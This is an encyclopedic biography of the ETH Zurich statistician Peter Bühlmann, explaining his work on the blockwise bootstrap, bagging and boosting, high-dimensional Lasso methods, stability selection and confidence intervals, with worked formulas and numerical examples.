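# Peter Bühlmann: a statistician's work from boosting to causality

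## Training, posts and honours

Peter Bühlmann (born 1965) is a Swiss mathematician and statistician at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university where he also studied. He develops statistical methods for large and complicated data sets, many of them from biology and medicine. He is known for three bodies of work. In the early 2000s he and Bin Yu, a statistician at Berkeley, analysed boosting, a way of building an accurate predictor by adding up many weak ones. He then worked on high-dimensional data, which have more variables than observations, and wrote a book on the subject with Sara van de Geer in 2011. Since the late 2000s he has worked increasingly on causality. He looks for relations between variables that stay the same when conditions change, and uses them to make predictions that hold in new settings.

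### The thesis and the bootstrap

Bühlmann began as a specialist in time series. He studied mathematics at ETH from 1985 and received his diploma in 1990, winning ETH's Pólya Prize for the best mathematics diploma. He received his doctorate in 1993, according to *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Peter Bühlmann* from Leopoldina, the German National Academy of Sciences. Hans-Rudolf Künsch and Erwin Bolthausen supervised his thesis, *The Blockwise Bootstrap in Time Series and Empirical Processes*.

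Regression means estimating how a response depends on other measured variables, called covariates. A hospital might regress its daily admissions on temperature and day of the week. Each day's residual is the difference between the observed response and the value the fitted model gives for it. Small residuals don't show that a model predicts well, because adding enough covariates will produce them. With 100 days of data and 100 coefficients, a least-squares fit will generally reproduce every day exactly, including the random variation, and then predict day 101 badly. Fitting the noise in the data at hand, which makes predictions on new data worse, is called overfitting.

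A separate problem is judging how much an estimate would have changed if the data had come out differently, since statisticians usually can't collect the data again. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. The statistician draws n observations at random from the n at hand, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the estimate. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the recomputed estimates measures the uncertainty of the original estimate.

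That recipe works when the observations are independent of one another. In a time series they usually are not, since today's temperature resembles yesterday's. Take a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not drift over time, in which each value has variance σ² and values k steps apart have correlation ρₖ. For a long series, the average of n values has a variance of about

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …).

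Redrawing single observations scrambles their order, so the correlations in the redrawn series are close to zero and the second bracket is about 1. If the correlation in the original series halves with every step, so that ρₖ = 0.5ᵏ, the bracket should be 3. The ordinary bootstrap then puts the variance at a third of its true size and the standard error (its square root) about 42% too low. Collecting more data does not fix this, because redrawing scrambles a longer series just as thoroughly.

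The remedy is to redraw stretches of the series. One takes all runs of ℓ consecutive observations, draws n/ℓ of these blocks at random and lays them end to end. Inside a block, neighbours are still neighbours; the dependence breaks only at the joins. Of all pairs of values k steps apart, a share k/ℓ now straddles a join, so the bracket becomes

1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/ℓ)ρₖ for k from 1 to ℓ − 1.

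With blocks of ten and the same correlations, this comes to about 2.6, and the standard error is only about 7% too low. Longer blocks bring it closer to the true value, but they leave fewer separate stretches to draw from, which makes the estimate noisier. The block length therefore has to grow with the series, but more slowly.

Künsch had published this scheme in 1989 in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, which is listed among ETH Zurich's *Research Reports of Seminar für Statistik ETH*. His student Bühlmann extended it to empirical processes. For any threshold x, the share of observations below x differs from the true probability by some error. An empirical process is that error across all thresholds, or across a more general family of functions of the data. If the blockwise bootstrap reproduces the behaviour of the whole process, it also works for many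 of the statistics calculated from it, including medians and other quantiles, without a new proof for each. ETH Zurich's list of Bühlmann's publications has three papers on the blockwise bootstrap from 1994 and 1995, one of them with Künsch. In 1999 he and Künsch returned to the practical problem of choosing the block length.

### Berkeley and the return to Zürich

In 1994 Bühlmann went to the University of California, Berkeley, where he spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher and then two as Neyman Visiting Assistant Professor. The statistics department was much bigger and broader than the group at home, and in *Remembrance of Leo Breiman* (2010) he recalled enjoying that the science there was "perhaps a bit more speculative". Breiman, a statistician who had taken up machine learning late in his career, ran a reading group on the subject, which Bühlmann joined along with the PhD students.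 Bühlmann wrote that without Breiman his scientific life "would have gone a different way". Yu had returned to Berkeley as a faculty member in 1993, and her first office was on Breiman's floor, according to her *Remembering Leo* (2011).

Resampling was still his main subject in those years. The sieve bootstrap, from a 1997 paper, uses regression to avoid the breaks that occur where resampled blocks join. It regresses each value of the series on the previous p values. If the fit captures the dependence, the residuals are nearly independent and can be redrawn one at a time. Feeding the redrawn residuals back through the fitted equation produces a new series without breaks. The method is called a sieve because p increases with the length of the series, so the models become finer as data accumulate. If p is too large, the model overfits, and in the extreme case all the residuals are zero, so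 redrawing them produces no variation.

The block bootstrap needs no model, whereas the sieve bootstrap depends on a linear equation in past values describing the series tolerably well. With Peter Bickel of Berkeley, Bühlmann wrote two papers in 1996 and 1997 on what counts as a linear process. A linear equation makes little sense for series of categories, such as the letters of a DNA sequence. For such series, he and Adi Wyner developed variable length Markov chains, in which the number of past values that matter depends on what those values are. In 2002 Bühlmann used these chains as the model in a sieve bootstrap for categorical data.

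He returned to ETH in 1997. According to ETH Zurich's history of its statistics group, the university elected him to a third chair, new that year, but the history does not give his rank. Leopoldina lists him as assistant professor from 1997 to 2001, associate professor from 2001 to 2004 and full professor since then. The two accounts are compatible if he started in the chair at junior rank. Two of his closest collaborators later joined the group, van de Geer in 2005 and Nicolai Meinshausen in 2013.

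### Offices and honours

Bühlmann co-edited the *Annals of Statistics*, a leading journal of statistical theory, from 2010 to 2012 and chaired the ETH mathematics department from 2013 to 2017, as he records in *Other activities*. Since 2019 he has directed ETH Foundations of Data Science, which began with eleven professors from mathematics, computer science and information technology who agreed to spend more time on the mathematical theory and algorithms behind data analysis. The initiative runs one programme for postdoctoral researchers and one for visitors. ETH+, the university's fund for projects that cross departments, provided 2.7 million Swiss francs, according to *ETH promotes data science research*, an article by the Swiss investment promotion agency S-GE. Bühlmann told the university that data science was new, and that statistics, computer science and information technology each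 supplied only part of it.

Bühlmann still held the professorship and the directorship in May 2026, according to the notice for his colloquium *Causality-Inspired Machine Learning* (2026) at the Politecnico di Milano. Some biographical information also lists him as Saw Swee Hock Professor of Statistics at the National University of Singapore from 2024, but this is harder to confirm. The Milan notice does not mention the post. Neither does the Singapore department's announcement of *Perturbation Data Science* (2024), a lecture he gave there that November, which lists him only as a professor at ETH Zürich.

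Bühlmann received three of his main honours in 2018. Britain's Royal Statistical Society gave him its Guy Medal in Silver for work including stability selection, a method for choosing variables more reliably, and causal inference from relations that stay the same across conditions. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics, an international society, chose him for its Neyman Award and Lecture. He explained in the lecture how such stable relations connect causality with robust prediction, and published it in 2020 as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. The European Research Council awarded him an Advanced Grant, its funding for established researchers, for the project *Statistics, Prediction and Causality for Large-Scale Data*. The project's publications listed in CORDIS, the EU's research database, range from pure theory to software for intensive-care records.

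The Leopoldina elected Bühlmann to its Mathematics Section in 2022. In its profile of him, the academy emphasizes his basic research on high-dimensional models and causal inference, and its use in molecular biology and medicine. In 2024 he received the Wald Award and Lectureship of the IMS. The honour can include more than one lecture, but Bühlmann gave only one, at the World Congress in Probability and Statistics in Bochum in August 2024. He explained in *Invariance in multiple data distributions* that he wanted to leave more time for other participants, especially younger ones. He spoke about what one can learn from data that come from several sources or conditions.

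A 2021 article on anchor regression, a method for prediction under changed conditions, won a 2026 Frontiers of Science Award. Bühlmann wrote it with Dominik Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Jonas Peters. It was one of 118 works from the past ten years that the International Congress for Basic Science selected across mathematics, physics, and information sciences and engineering, according to Stanford Statistics' *Candès, Rothenhäusler among 2026 Frontiers of Science Award honorees* (2026). In 2012, ETH gave Bühlmann the Golden Tricycle, a prize for family-friendly supervisors.

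### The 2023 presidential address

Bühlmann was president of the IMS in 2022–23. He gave his presidential address in Toronto in 2023 and published the text as *IMS* (2023). In it he discussed the society's name and asked what the "M" for "Mathematical" should stand for now that data analysis had spread far beyond statistics.

Yu, an earlier president, had used her 2014 address to tell statisticians "Let Us Own Data Science". Bühlmann called this a great message for almost ten years, but thought that "owning data science is a too big endeavor for the statistics community alone". He called on statisticians instead to shape the foundations of data science. Earlier in the talk, he had noted that the IMS had 4,670 members and the American Statistical Association about 19,000, compared with about 110,000 in the Association for Computing Machinery and about 427,000 in the IEEE, the engineers' society.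 These figures overstate the gap, since a great many IEEE engineers never analyse data for a living, but they still make it hard to imagine statisticians in charge of the field.

Bühlmann disagreed with Yu less than their slogans suggest. Her "own" came with a footnote saying that it did not exclude other owners, and he attached the same footnote to "shape". But Yu claimed data science as a whole, together with others, while Bühlmann wanted a part in shaping its foundations, where he thought the society's long experience in mathematics mattered most. He had been running something similar at ETH since 2019, with computer scientists as partners.

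By foundations he meant general principles, new frameworks for methods and computation, and mathematical theory. He wanted the problems to come from neuroscience, climate science and personalised medicine, and from questions in machine learning such as fairness, privacy and combining data from different sources. He thought statisticians should "critically debate new developments" as well as build new theory. He did not consider theory better than applications, or applications more relevant than theory. This issue had long been contentious in the society. Its founders set it up in 1935 after the American Statistical Association fell out with its mathematically minded members over a journal. The journal's first editor, Harry Carver, then kept it going for a time at his own expense.

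Bühlmann also argued that statistics remains tied to pure mathematics, and told two stories in support. The first was about Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician who had worked in the pharmaceutical industry and who proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014. The inequality concerns two convex sets A and B, each symmetric about the centre of a bell-shaped distribution in any number of dimensions. The probability of landing in both is at least the product of the separate probabilities, P(A ∩ B) ≥ P(A)P(B). The second was about Yuansi Chen, a former student of Yu's, and the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a flat cut divides a high-dimensional convex body into two equal halves with the smallest possible area, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the dimension. It matters to statisticians because a body with a narrow waist would trap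 the random walks they use to simulate from complicated distributions.

Bühlmann credited Chen with proving the conjecture, which slightly overstates the result. Chen's 2021 paper gives an "almost constant" bound, as its title states. CORDIS lists the paper among the publications of Bühlmann's own European grant, so he was speaking partly of work that his project had supported. Both stories are good evidence that statisticians can still contribute to mathematics. They are weaker evidence for his larger claim that mathematical statistics can shape the foundations of data science, for which he offered a list of open problems but no worked case.

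## Boosting and bagging as statistical methods

By the late 1990s, machine-learning researchers had found that combining many simple predictors often worked much better than perfecting a single one. The best-known example was AdaBoost, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire for sorting observations into two classes. It fits a simple classifier, gives more weight to the observations that were misclassified, fits another classifier to the reweighted data, and repeats these steps. The final classification is decided by a vote among all the classifiers. The error on new data often kept falling even after AdaBoost had classified every observation in the original data correctly, although hundreds of rounds should have led to heavy overfitting. Bühlmann and Yu (2002) called the reason for this "the burning question" in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, which appeared in its final form in 2003.

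### Bagging and hard decisions

They had already worked on the same question for bagging, a simpler method that Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", fits the same kind of predictor to each of about 50 bootstrap samples and averages the predictions. Breiman had noticed that it helped most with unstable predictors, whose output changes a lot when the data change a little, but explained this only informally.

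In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) traced the instability to hard yes-or-no decisions. A decision tree, which consists of such decisions, might predict one value for days above 25 degrees and another for cooler days. If a slightly different sample moves the cut-off to 23, the prediction for a day of 24 degrees jumps.

Their simplest example is a rule that predicts 1 if the sample average is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold equals the true mean, the two predictions are about equally likely in large samples, so the variance is about 1/4 and more data do not reduce it. Bagging replaces the 0 or 1 with the share of bootstrap averages at or below the threshold. If the sample average lies one standard error above the threshold, for example, the bagged rule predicts about 0.16 instead of 0. When the threshold equals the true mean, this share is spread evenly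 between 0 and 1 over repeated large samples, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original rule's. Bagging adds a small bias when the threshold differs from the mean, but the total error still falls as long as the two are within about 2.3 standard errors of each other.

By the same reasoning, bagging a plain average is useless because it just returns the average. Bagging also does little for MARS, a regression method that joins straight lines at estimated kinks, because its predictions bend at the kinks but do not jump.

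Trees were harder to analyse. The error in a tree's cut-off shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so a thousand times more data makes the unstable zone around the cut-off ten times narrower. A large tree has many such zones. The ordinary bootstrap also fails to reproduce the distribution of the cut-off, so Bühlmann and Yu proved their result for subagging, a variant of bagging that averages over random subsamples drawn without replacement. They left the exact analysis of bagged trees open.

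In simulations, bagging and subagging on half samples performed almost identically. Bühlmann and Yu fitted stumps, which are trees with a single split, to 100 observations scattered around a straight line. Bagging reduced the mean squared error from 0.076 to 0.033, and subagging reduced it to 0.031. They measured this error around the average stump, so it includes the predictor's variance but not the bias from fitting a stump to a straight line. They also corrected the belief that bagging needs a complicated predictor, since a stump in one variable has only three parameters.

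### L2Boosting and its slow overfitting

Bagging leaves the bias of a predictor roughly where it was. Boosting can reduce it, because each new fit works on what the earlier ones missed. Bühlmann and Yu studied a version for regression, L2Boosting, which Jerome Friedman had developed and which is simple enough to analyse exactly:

1. Start with a prediction of zero for every observation.
2. Compute the residuals.
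3. Fit a simple predictor, the learner, to the residuals.
4. Add this fit to the current prediction.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop before the fit has absorbed too much of the noise.

John Tukey had proposed doing this twice, under the name "twicing", in 1977.

The analysis is easiest for a linear learner, whose fitted values are weighted sums of the responses with weights that do not depend on the responses. One example is a smoothing spline, which draws a smooth curve through the data and penalizes wiggles. One can split the data into components, each of which the learner multiplies by its own eigenvalue λ, a number between 0 and 1. For a smoothing spline, λ is close to 1 for slow trends and close to 0 for rapid wiggles.

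Take one component, made up of a signal μ and noise ε with variance σ². The first fit recovers λ(μ + ε) and leaves a residual of (1 − λ)(μ + ε). The second recovers the share λ of that residual and leaves (1 − λ)²(μ + ε). After m fits the residual is (1 − λ)ᵐ(μ + ε), so the prediction has recovered the share 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ of the signal and the same share of the noise. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of

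squared bias = (1 − λ)²ᵐ μ²

and

variance = [1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ]² σ².

The bias falls exponentially. The variance rises towards σ² and never passes it. With λ = 0.2, a squared signal of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Fits | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
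| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error here is lowest after seven fits. Continuing to 20 fits raises it by about a fifth, and continuing indefinitely raises it by a quarter, to the noise variance. In ordinary regression each additional coefficient adds the same amount of variance, but here the fourth fit adds the most, 0.11, and the twenty-first adds less than 0.005. This is why boosting overfits so slowly, at least in regression. Early stopping is still worthwhile as a form of regularization, which restrains the fit to limit overfitting.

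The formulas also show why the learner should be weak. With λ = 0.9 and the same signal and noise, the error is 0.85 after one fit and 0.98 after two, so the first boosting step already increases the error. If every λ is 0 or 1, as in ordinary least squares on a fixed set of variables, the learner fits zero to the residuals, and boosting changes nothing.

In practice nobody knows μ or σ², so the number of fits has to be chosen using the data. Bühlmann and Yu used five-fold cross-validation. They set aside each fifth of the data in turn, fitted to the rest, and chose the number of fits that best predicted the held-out parts. They also proved that boosting a smoothing spline, if stopped at the right time, reaches the best possible rate of convergence for curves of a given smoothness, even curves smoother than those the spline was designed for. The user doesn't have to know how smooth the curve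 is.

Bühlmann and Yu expected boosting to have a practical advantage in problems with many variables, and tested this on simulated data with 100 covariates and only 200 observations. The response was a sum of straight lines and sine waves in all the covariates, multiplied by a factor that depended on half of them, plus noise. At each step, the algorithm fitted a smoothing spline to the one covariate that best explained the residuals and added half of that fit to the model. Its mean squared error averaged 11.87 over ten simulated data sets, compared with 25.19 for MARS, or 15.05 when the MARS fits were also shrunk by half. An additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per selected covariate, averaged 14.44 with the same shrinkage, even though they gave it the best number of covariates, which an analyst would not know.

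The comparison used only ten data sets, but boosting's lead over shrunken MARS and the shrunken additive model was statistically significant. On real ozone measurements from Los Angeles, with eight covariates and 330 observations, boosting had a slightly higher error than the additive model, 17.78 against 17.41.

### More variables than observations

Picking one covariate at a time also works for linear models. At each step the algorithm regresses the residuals on every covariate separately, picks the one that reduces them most, and adds a small part of its fit to the model, often a tenth. Covariates it never picks keep a coefficient of zero. Bühlmann (2006), in *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models*, proved that this procedure is consistent even when the number of covariates grows almost exponentially with the number of observations n. This means that the gap between the estimated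 and true regression functions, averaged over new observations, shrinks to zero as n grows.

The theorem has five conditions:

- p grows no faster than exp(Cn^(1−ξ)), for some constant C and some ξ between 0 and 1.
- The sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients stays bounded. Every covariate may matter, but most can matter only slightly.
- The covariates are bounded.
- Very large noise values are rare enough. The closer p comes to exponential growth, the stricter this condition is.
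- The number of boosting steps increases with n, but slowly enough.

Bühlmann proved the theorem without any assumption about correlations between the covariates. This matters for data such as gene expression measurements, where many variables are correlated. But the theorem only covers prediction. It gives no rate of convergence and doesn't guarantee that boosting picks the right covariates. It also doesn't specify how many steps to take with a given data set. Bühlmann proposed a separate criterion for choosing that number, which is quicker than cross-validation.

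*High-Dimensional L2Boosting* (2016) later partly filled in the missing convergence rate by proving that two modified versions of L2Boosting converge as fast as the Lasso, a penalized form of least squares, when few covariates matter. Plain L2Boosting and the Lasso are different but closely related methods, and they often give similar solutions when the boosting steps are very small.

Bühlmann and the Munich statistician Hothorn surveyed this work for statisticians in *Boosting Algorithms* (2007). The survey treats boosting as gradient descent. One chooses a loss function, works out how each observation's prediction should change to reduce the loss, and fits the learner to those changes. For squared error, these changes are the residuals, which gives L2Boosting. Other losses extend the method to classification and survival times. Bühlmann and Hothorn also advised choosing a learner with low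 variance, even if its bias is high, because further steps can remove bias.

The survey came with mboost, a free package for the statistical language R that readers could use to reproduce every analysis in the paper. One example used body measurements of 71 women to predict their body fat, which an accurate but expensive X-ray scan had measured. Boosting stopped after 45 steps with seven of nine measurements in the model, including all three selected in an earlier analysis. Another example used 7,129 gene expression levels from 49 breast tumours to predict whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The fit took 3.6 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, and after 100 steps the model contained 33 genes.

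### The dispute over classification

The journal printed the survey with a sharp reply, *Comment*, by Buja, Mease and Wyner (2007). They accepted that the statistical view had produced useful new methods but denied that it explained AdaBoost, where the puzzle had started. Wyner had developed variable length Markov chains with Bühlmann.

On the statistical view, AdaBoost estimates the log-odds of the two classes, which give the probability of each class. Buja and colleagues pointed to a simulation in which the true probabilities were all 0.1 or 0.9. AdaBoost's estimates soon went below 0.01 and above 0.99, yet its classifications continued to improve. A classifier only has to put each case on the right side of one half, so it can be excellent even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In other examples, the fit of the probabilities got worse from the first step, so anyone using it to decide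 when to stop would have stopped at once. The classification error, however, was lowest at the last step, after at least 800 steps.

They also objected to the advice on learners. Breiman had initially praised boosting with large trees, which have low bias and high variance. The L2Boosting formulas can't explain that success, because in them every further step raises the variance. If boosting improves large trees by lowering their variance, as Breiman first thought, the theory leaves out the most important part of how boosting works.

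Their most awkward example was a version of AdaBoost that takes steps twice the usual size. Each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the loss that the algorithm is supposed to reduce exactly the same. This version still classified new data about as well as AdaBoost.

In *Rejoinder*, Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007) conceded that good classification and good probability estimates conflict, that classification needs more boosting steps, and that their own stopping criterion was suited to probabilities. But they thought it dangerous to tell people that early stopping might do harm. They estimated that continuing had improved classification by only 1–2% in their critics' examples, while in other applications the harm from not stopping could be huge.

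They had a better answer on one disputed simulation, in which large trees had beaten stumps although the boundary between the classes was additive, meaning that each covariate contributed to it separately. They replied that for boosting the log-odds have to be additive, which they were not in that simulation. They changed the model so that five of 20 covariates each added a separate amount to the log-odds. Over 50 repetitions with 100 observations each, stumps did better than trees with about six to eight end points. This rebuts the counterexample and clarifies that the advice to use stumps applies when the log-odds are roughly additive.

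The rejoinder answered the other criticisms less well. Bühlmann and Hothorn called it "debatable" whether the double-step algorithm was boosting, and said that it fell outside gradient descent. It does, but that helps their critics, because if an algorithm that makes no progress in reducing the loss classifies as well as AdaBoost, reducing the loss is probably not the whole reason that AdaBoost works. On variance, they said that combining boosting with bagging often helped, but that doesn't explain why AdaBoost does well with large trees without bagging.

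The exchange left the statistical view as a sound account of boosting for regression and probability estimation, but an incomplete one for classification. Bühlmann and Yu had offered a partial explanation for the classification case, arguing that errors in the estimated function matter only near the boundary between the classes, so classification should resist overfitting even more than regression does. But when they randomly flipped the class labels of a breast cancer data set with probability 25% or 40%, a close relative of AdaBoost overfitted early, even with stumps.

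Bühlmann and Hothorn conceded that AdaBoost's overfitting behaviour was "not well understood". They wanted to know whether there was a relevant class of problems in which AdaBoost never overfits, however long it runs. They wrote that simulations couldn't answer this because no computer can run infinitely many steps, and that the answer would have to come from a proof.

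## Finding the variables that matter among thousands

A biologist who has measured 4,000 genes in each of 100 samples usually wants to know which genes affect the outcome. Bühlmann's theorem on L2Boosting left that question open. Much of his later work on data with more variables (p) than observations (n) dealt with how to choose variables and how far to trust the choice.

Ordinary least squares cannot make this choice. It minimizes the sum of squared residuals, and when p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients reach the same minimum because some covariates are exact linear combinations of others in the data. For example, if the third covariate equals the sum of the first two in every observation, the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same predictions, and so does any weighted average of them.

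The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced under that name in 1996, adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼXᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where Yᵢ is the response, Xᵢⱼ the value of covariate j, βⱼ its coefficient and λ the strength of the penalty. In the example, the Lasso prefers (0, 0, 1), whose absolute coefficients add up to 1 instead of 2.

The penalty also sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the covariates are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the Lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2, or to zero if the coefficient is smaller than that in absolute value. With λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.1 becomes 0. Penalizing squared coefficients would shrink them without removing any. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients would remove some, but searching through all subsets of variables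 quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows.

### Networks of dependencies

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, used the method to recover networks. Two variables are linked if they still depend on each other after accounting for all the others. If gene A drives gene B and B drives gene C, then A and C are correlated but not linked, because B explains the correlation.

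Even ten variables can form about 35 trillion different networks. Rather than compare whole networks, Meinshausen and Bühlmann regressed each variable on all the others with the Lasso and counted those with non-zero coefficients as its neighbours. Sometimes B has a non-zero coefficient in the regression for A, but A does not have one in the regression for B. The analyst can link two variables only when both coefficients are non-zero, or when at least one is. In large samples, the two rules give the same network.

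They proved that for normally distributed data this method finds exactly the right links with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, even if p grows as any fixed power of n. Each variable must have few neighbours compared with n, and the links must not be too weak. The most restrictive condition, neighbourhood stability, limits the correlations between variables. For any variable A and any variable B that is not its neighbour, we can regress B on the true neighbours of A and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign for any neighbour with a negative effect on A. The sum must stay between −1 and 1.

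The reason is that the Lasso shrinks the coefficients of the true neighbours, which leaves part of their effect in the residuals. Every variable in the fitted model has a covariance of exactly λ/2 with the residuals, ignoring the sign, and a variable stays out only if its covariance is no larger. Suppose A has two uncorrelated neighbours with positive effects, and B has a regression coefficient of 0.6 on each. If B were left out, its covariance with the residuals would be 1.2 × λ/2, which is too large, so the Lasso includes it. If one of the two effects on A were negative, the neighbours' contributions to B's covariance would cancel.

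More data do not solve this problem. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that if the sum exceeds 1 for some variable, the probability of finding a neighbourhood free of false members falls to zero as the sample grows, under the penalties in their theorem. An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on the neighbours the analysis is supposed to find.

Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing λ, also causes trouble because it is meant to find the penalty that predicts best. In an example with only one correlated pair of variables, that penalty almost always gave the wrong neighbours in large samples. A penalty strong enough to keep out the noise shrinks the one real coefficient too much for good prediction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a stronger penalty, which limits the chance of joining two unconnected parts of the network.

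They simulated a network of 1,000 variables with 1,747 links among about 500,000 pairs. From 600 observations, the method found 1,109 of the links and added only two false ones. It missed more than a third of the links, although the network was favourable because no variable had more than four. On smaller networks of 30 variables with 40 observations, it found about 21 correct links for every five false ones, compared with about two for an older stepwise method.

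### The price of not knowing which variables matter

Prediction requires weaker assumptions than variable selection. Bühlmann and van de Geer's 2011 book, *Statistics for High-Dimensional Data*, covers the field's methods, theory and applications. It includes a bound on the Lasso's error that holds under van de Geer's compatibility condition and doesn't require neighbourhood stability.

When p exceeds n, one can always change the coefficients in some way that leaves every fitted value the same. The compatibility condition permits this only if the change falls mostly on variables that do not matter. Formally, take any change in which the irrelevant coefficients move by at most three times as much in total as the relevant ones. With s relevant variables, the condition requires that

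(total change in the relevant coefficients)² ≤ (s/φ²) × (mean squared change in the fitted values)

for some constant φ above zero. If the true coefficients are (1, 1, 0) in the earlier example, the condition fails, because moving to (0, 0, 1) changes the relevant coefficients by 2 and the fitted values not at all. The network example with coefficients of 0.6 can satisfy it. There the Lasso would still let in the false variable B, but with enough data it would predict well.

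Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, compared this condition with its many alternatives and found it the least restrictive. They described it as "just a condition to make the proof go through".

With a suitable penalty, the mean squared gap between the fitted values and the true regression function is then of order s·log(p)/n. An analyst who already knew the s relevant variables could use least squares, with an error of s/n times the noise variance. Having to search for them multiplies the error by about log(p), which only doubles when the number of variables rises from a thousand to a million.

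The constant in front, however, is large. In the version that van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013) give in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, it is at least 64 times the noise variance. For five relevant variables among 1,000 and 100 observations, the bound exceeds 22 times the noise variance. The bound explains how the error scales, but it is too large to be a useful guarantee for a data set of that size.

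### Stability selection

For choosing variables, the difficulties with λ and with correlated noise remained. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, returned to resampling for an answer. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2010, describes a procedure that one can wrap around almost any selection method:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on this half and note which variables it chooses.
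3. Repeat this about 100 times with new halves.
4. Keep the variables that turn up in at least a share π of the runs.

Let q be the average number of variables chosen per run, and V the number of noise variables that the procedure keeps by mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, for π above one half,

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With p = 1,000 and π = 0.9, choosing at most 28 variables per run keeps the expected number of false selections below 1, since 28²/800 = 0.98. With π = 0.6, the limit is 14 variables per run. The analyst doesn't need to know the noise level, which is very hard to estimate when p is much larger than n.

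In the proof, a noise variable has at most a q/p chance, here 2.8%, of being selected in any one half. Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so the chance that both select it is at most 0.0784%. A variable selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both members of at least 80% of the pairs, because the 10% of halves that miss it can affect at most 20% of the pairs. For a noise variable, the share of pairs in which both halves select it averages at most 0.0784%, so the probability that this share reaches 80% is at most 0.0784/80, or 0.098%. Over 1,000 variables, this gives an average of at most 0.98 false selections. The argument depends on using halves, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which combines stability selection with boosting, points out that larger subsamples would need a different bound.

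The q/p figure relies on two assumptions. The first, that the selection method is no worse than random guessing, is easy to accept. The second is that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selection. This assumption fails if one noise gene is closely correlated with a relevant gene while other noise genes are not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann conceded that exchangeability is not guaranteed in real data, though the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

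Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. They split the data into two halves each time and used both. Their bound holds for any number of these pairs, even one, whereas the original strictly applies to an average over all possible halves. But it limits how many variables with a low probability of selection are selected, not how many noise variables are. If the Lasso picks the same noise gene in almost every half, that gene doesn't count as an error under their bound. Shah and Samworth argued that a procedure that only reruns another method can't be expected to do more. This is reasonable, but a biologist who wants to know how many of the selected genes are false still needs the original assumptions.

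Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed the randomized Lasso to keep out noise variables that are selected because of correlation. It raises each variable's penalty by a random factor in each run. A noise variable that depends on a particular balance of penalties then enters in only some runs, too few to reach the threshold. They proved that this method can select the right variables without neighbourhood stability, although it may miss those with small coefficients.

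They tried stability selection on data from a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with 4,088 gene expression levels in 115 samples. They drew six genes from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production and shuffled the values of all the others. The model that cross-validation chose for the ordinary Lasso contained 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of all the shuffled ones, and with the randomized Lasso it ranked all six ahead. They estimated that stability selection takes about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation. The extra computing helped here, though this was a single example and the six genes came from a strongly associated group.

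### Confidence intervals after the Lasso

Stability selection gives no range of plausible values for a coefficient. Bootstrapping the Lasso is not a safe way to get one. The Lasso's estimates are often exactly zero, so their distribution has a spike there, and its size depends on the unknown coefficient. Van de Geer, Bühlmann, Ritov and Dezeure dealt with this by undoing the zeros. Their de-sparsified Lasso, published in 2014, works as follows for covariate j:

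1. Regress the response on all covariates with the Lasso. Call the coefficient β̂ⱼ and the residuals rᵢ.
2. Regress covariate j on all the other covariates with the Lasso. The residuals Zᵢⱼ are the part of covariate j that the others do not explain.
3. Compute the corrected estimate b̂ⱼ = β̂ⱼ + (Σᵢ Zᵢⱼrᵢ)/(Σᵢ ZᵢⱼXᵢⱼ).

The correction puts back what the penalty took away. With fewer variables than observations, ordinary regression in step 2 would give exactly the least-squares coefficient. The corrected estimate is hardly ever zero and is approximately normal in large samples, so a 95% confidence interval is

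b̂ⱼ ± 1.96 σ √(Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ²)/(Σᵢ ZᵢⱼXᵢⱼ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which in practice one has to estimate. As van de Geer and colleagues acknowledged, the estimator is essentially one that Zhang and Zhang had proposed. Their own contribution was to prove that its variance is the smallest possible in large samples, and to extend the method to models such as logistic regression. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, reviewed this and other approaches together with hdi, a package for R.

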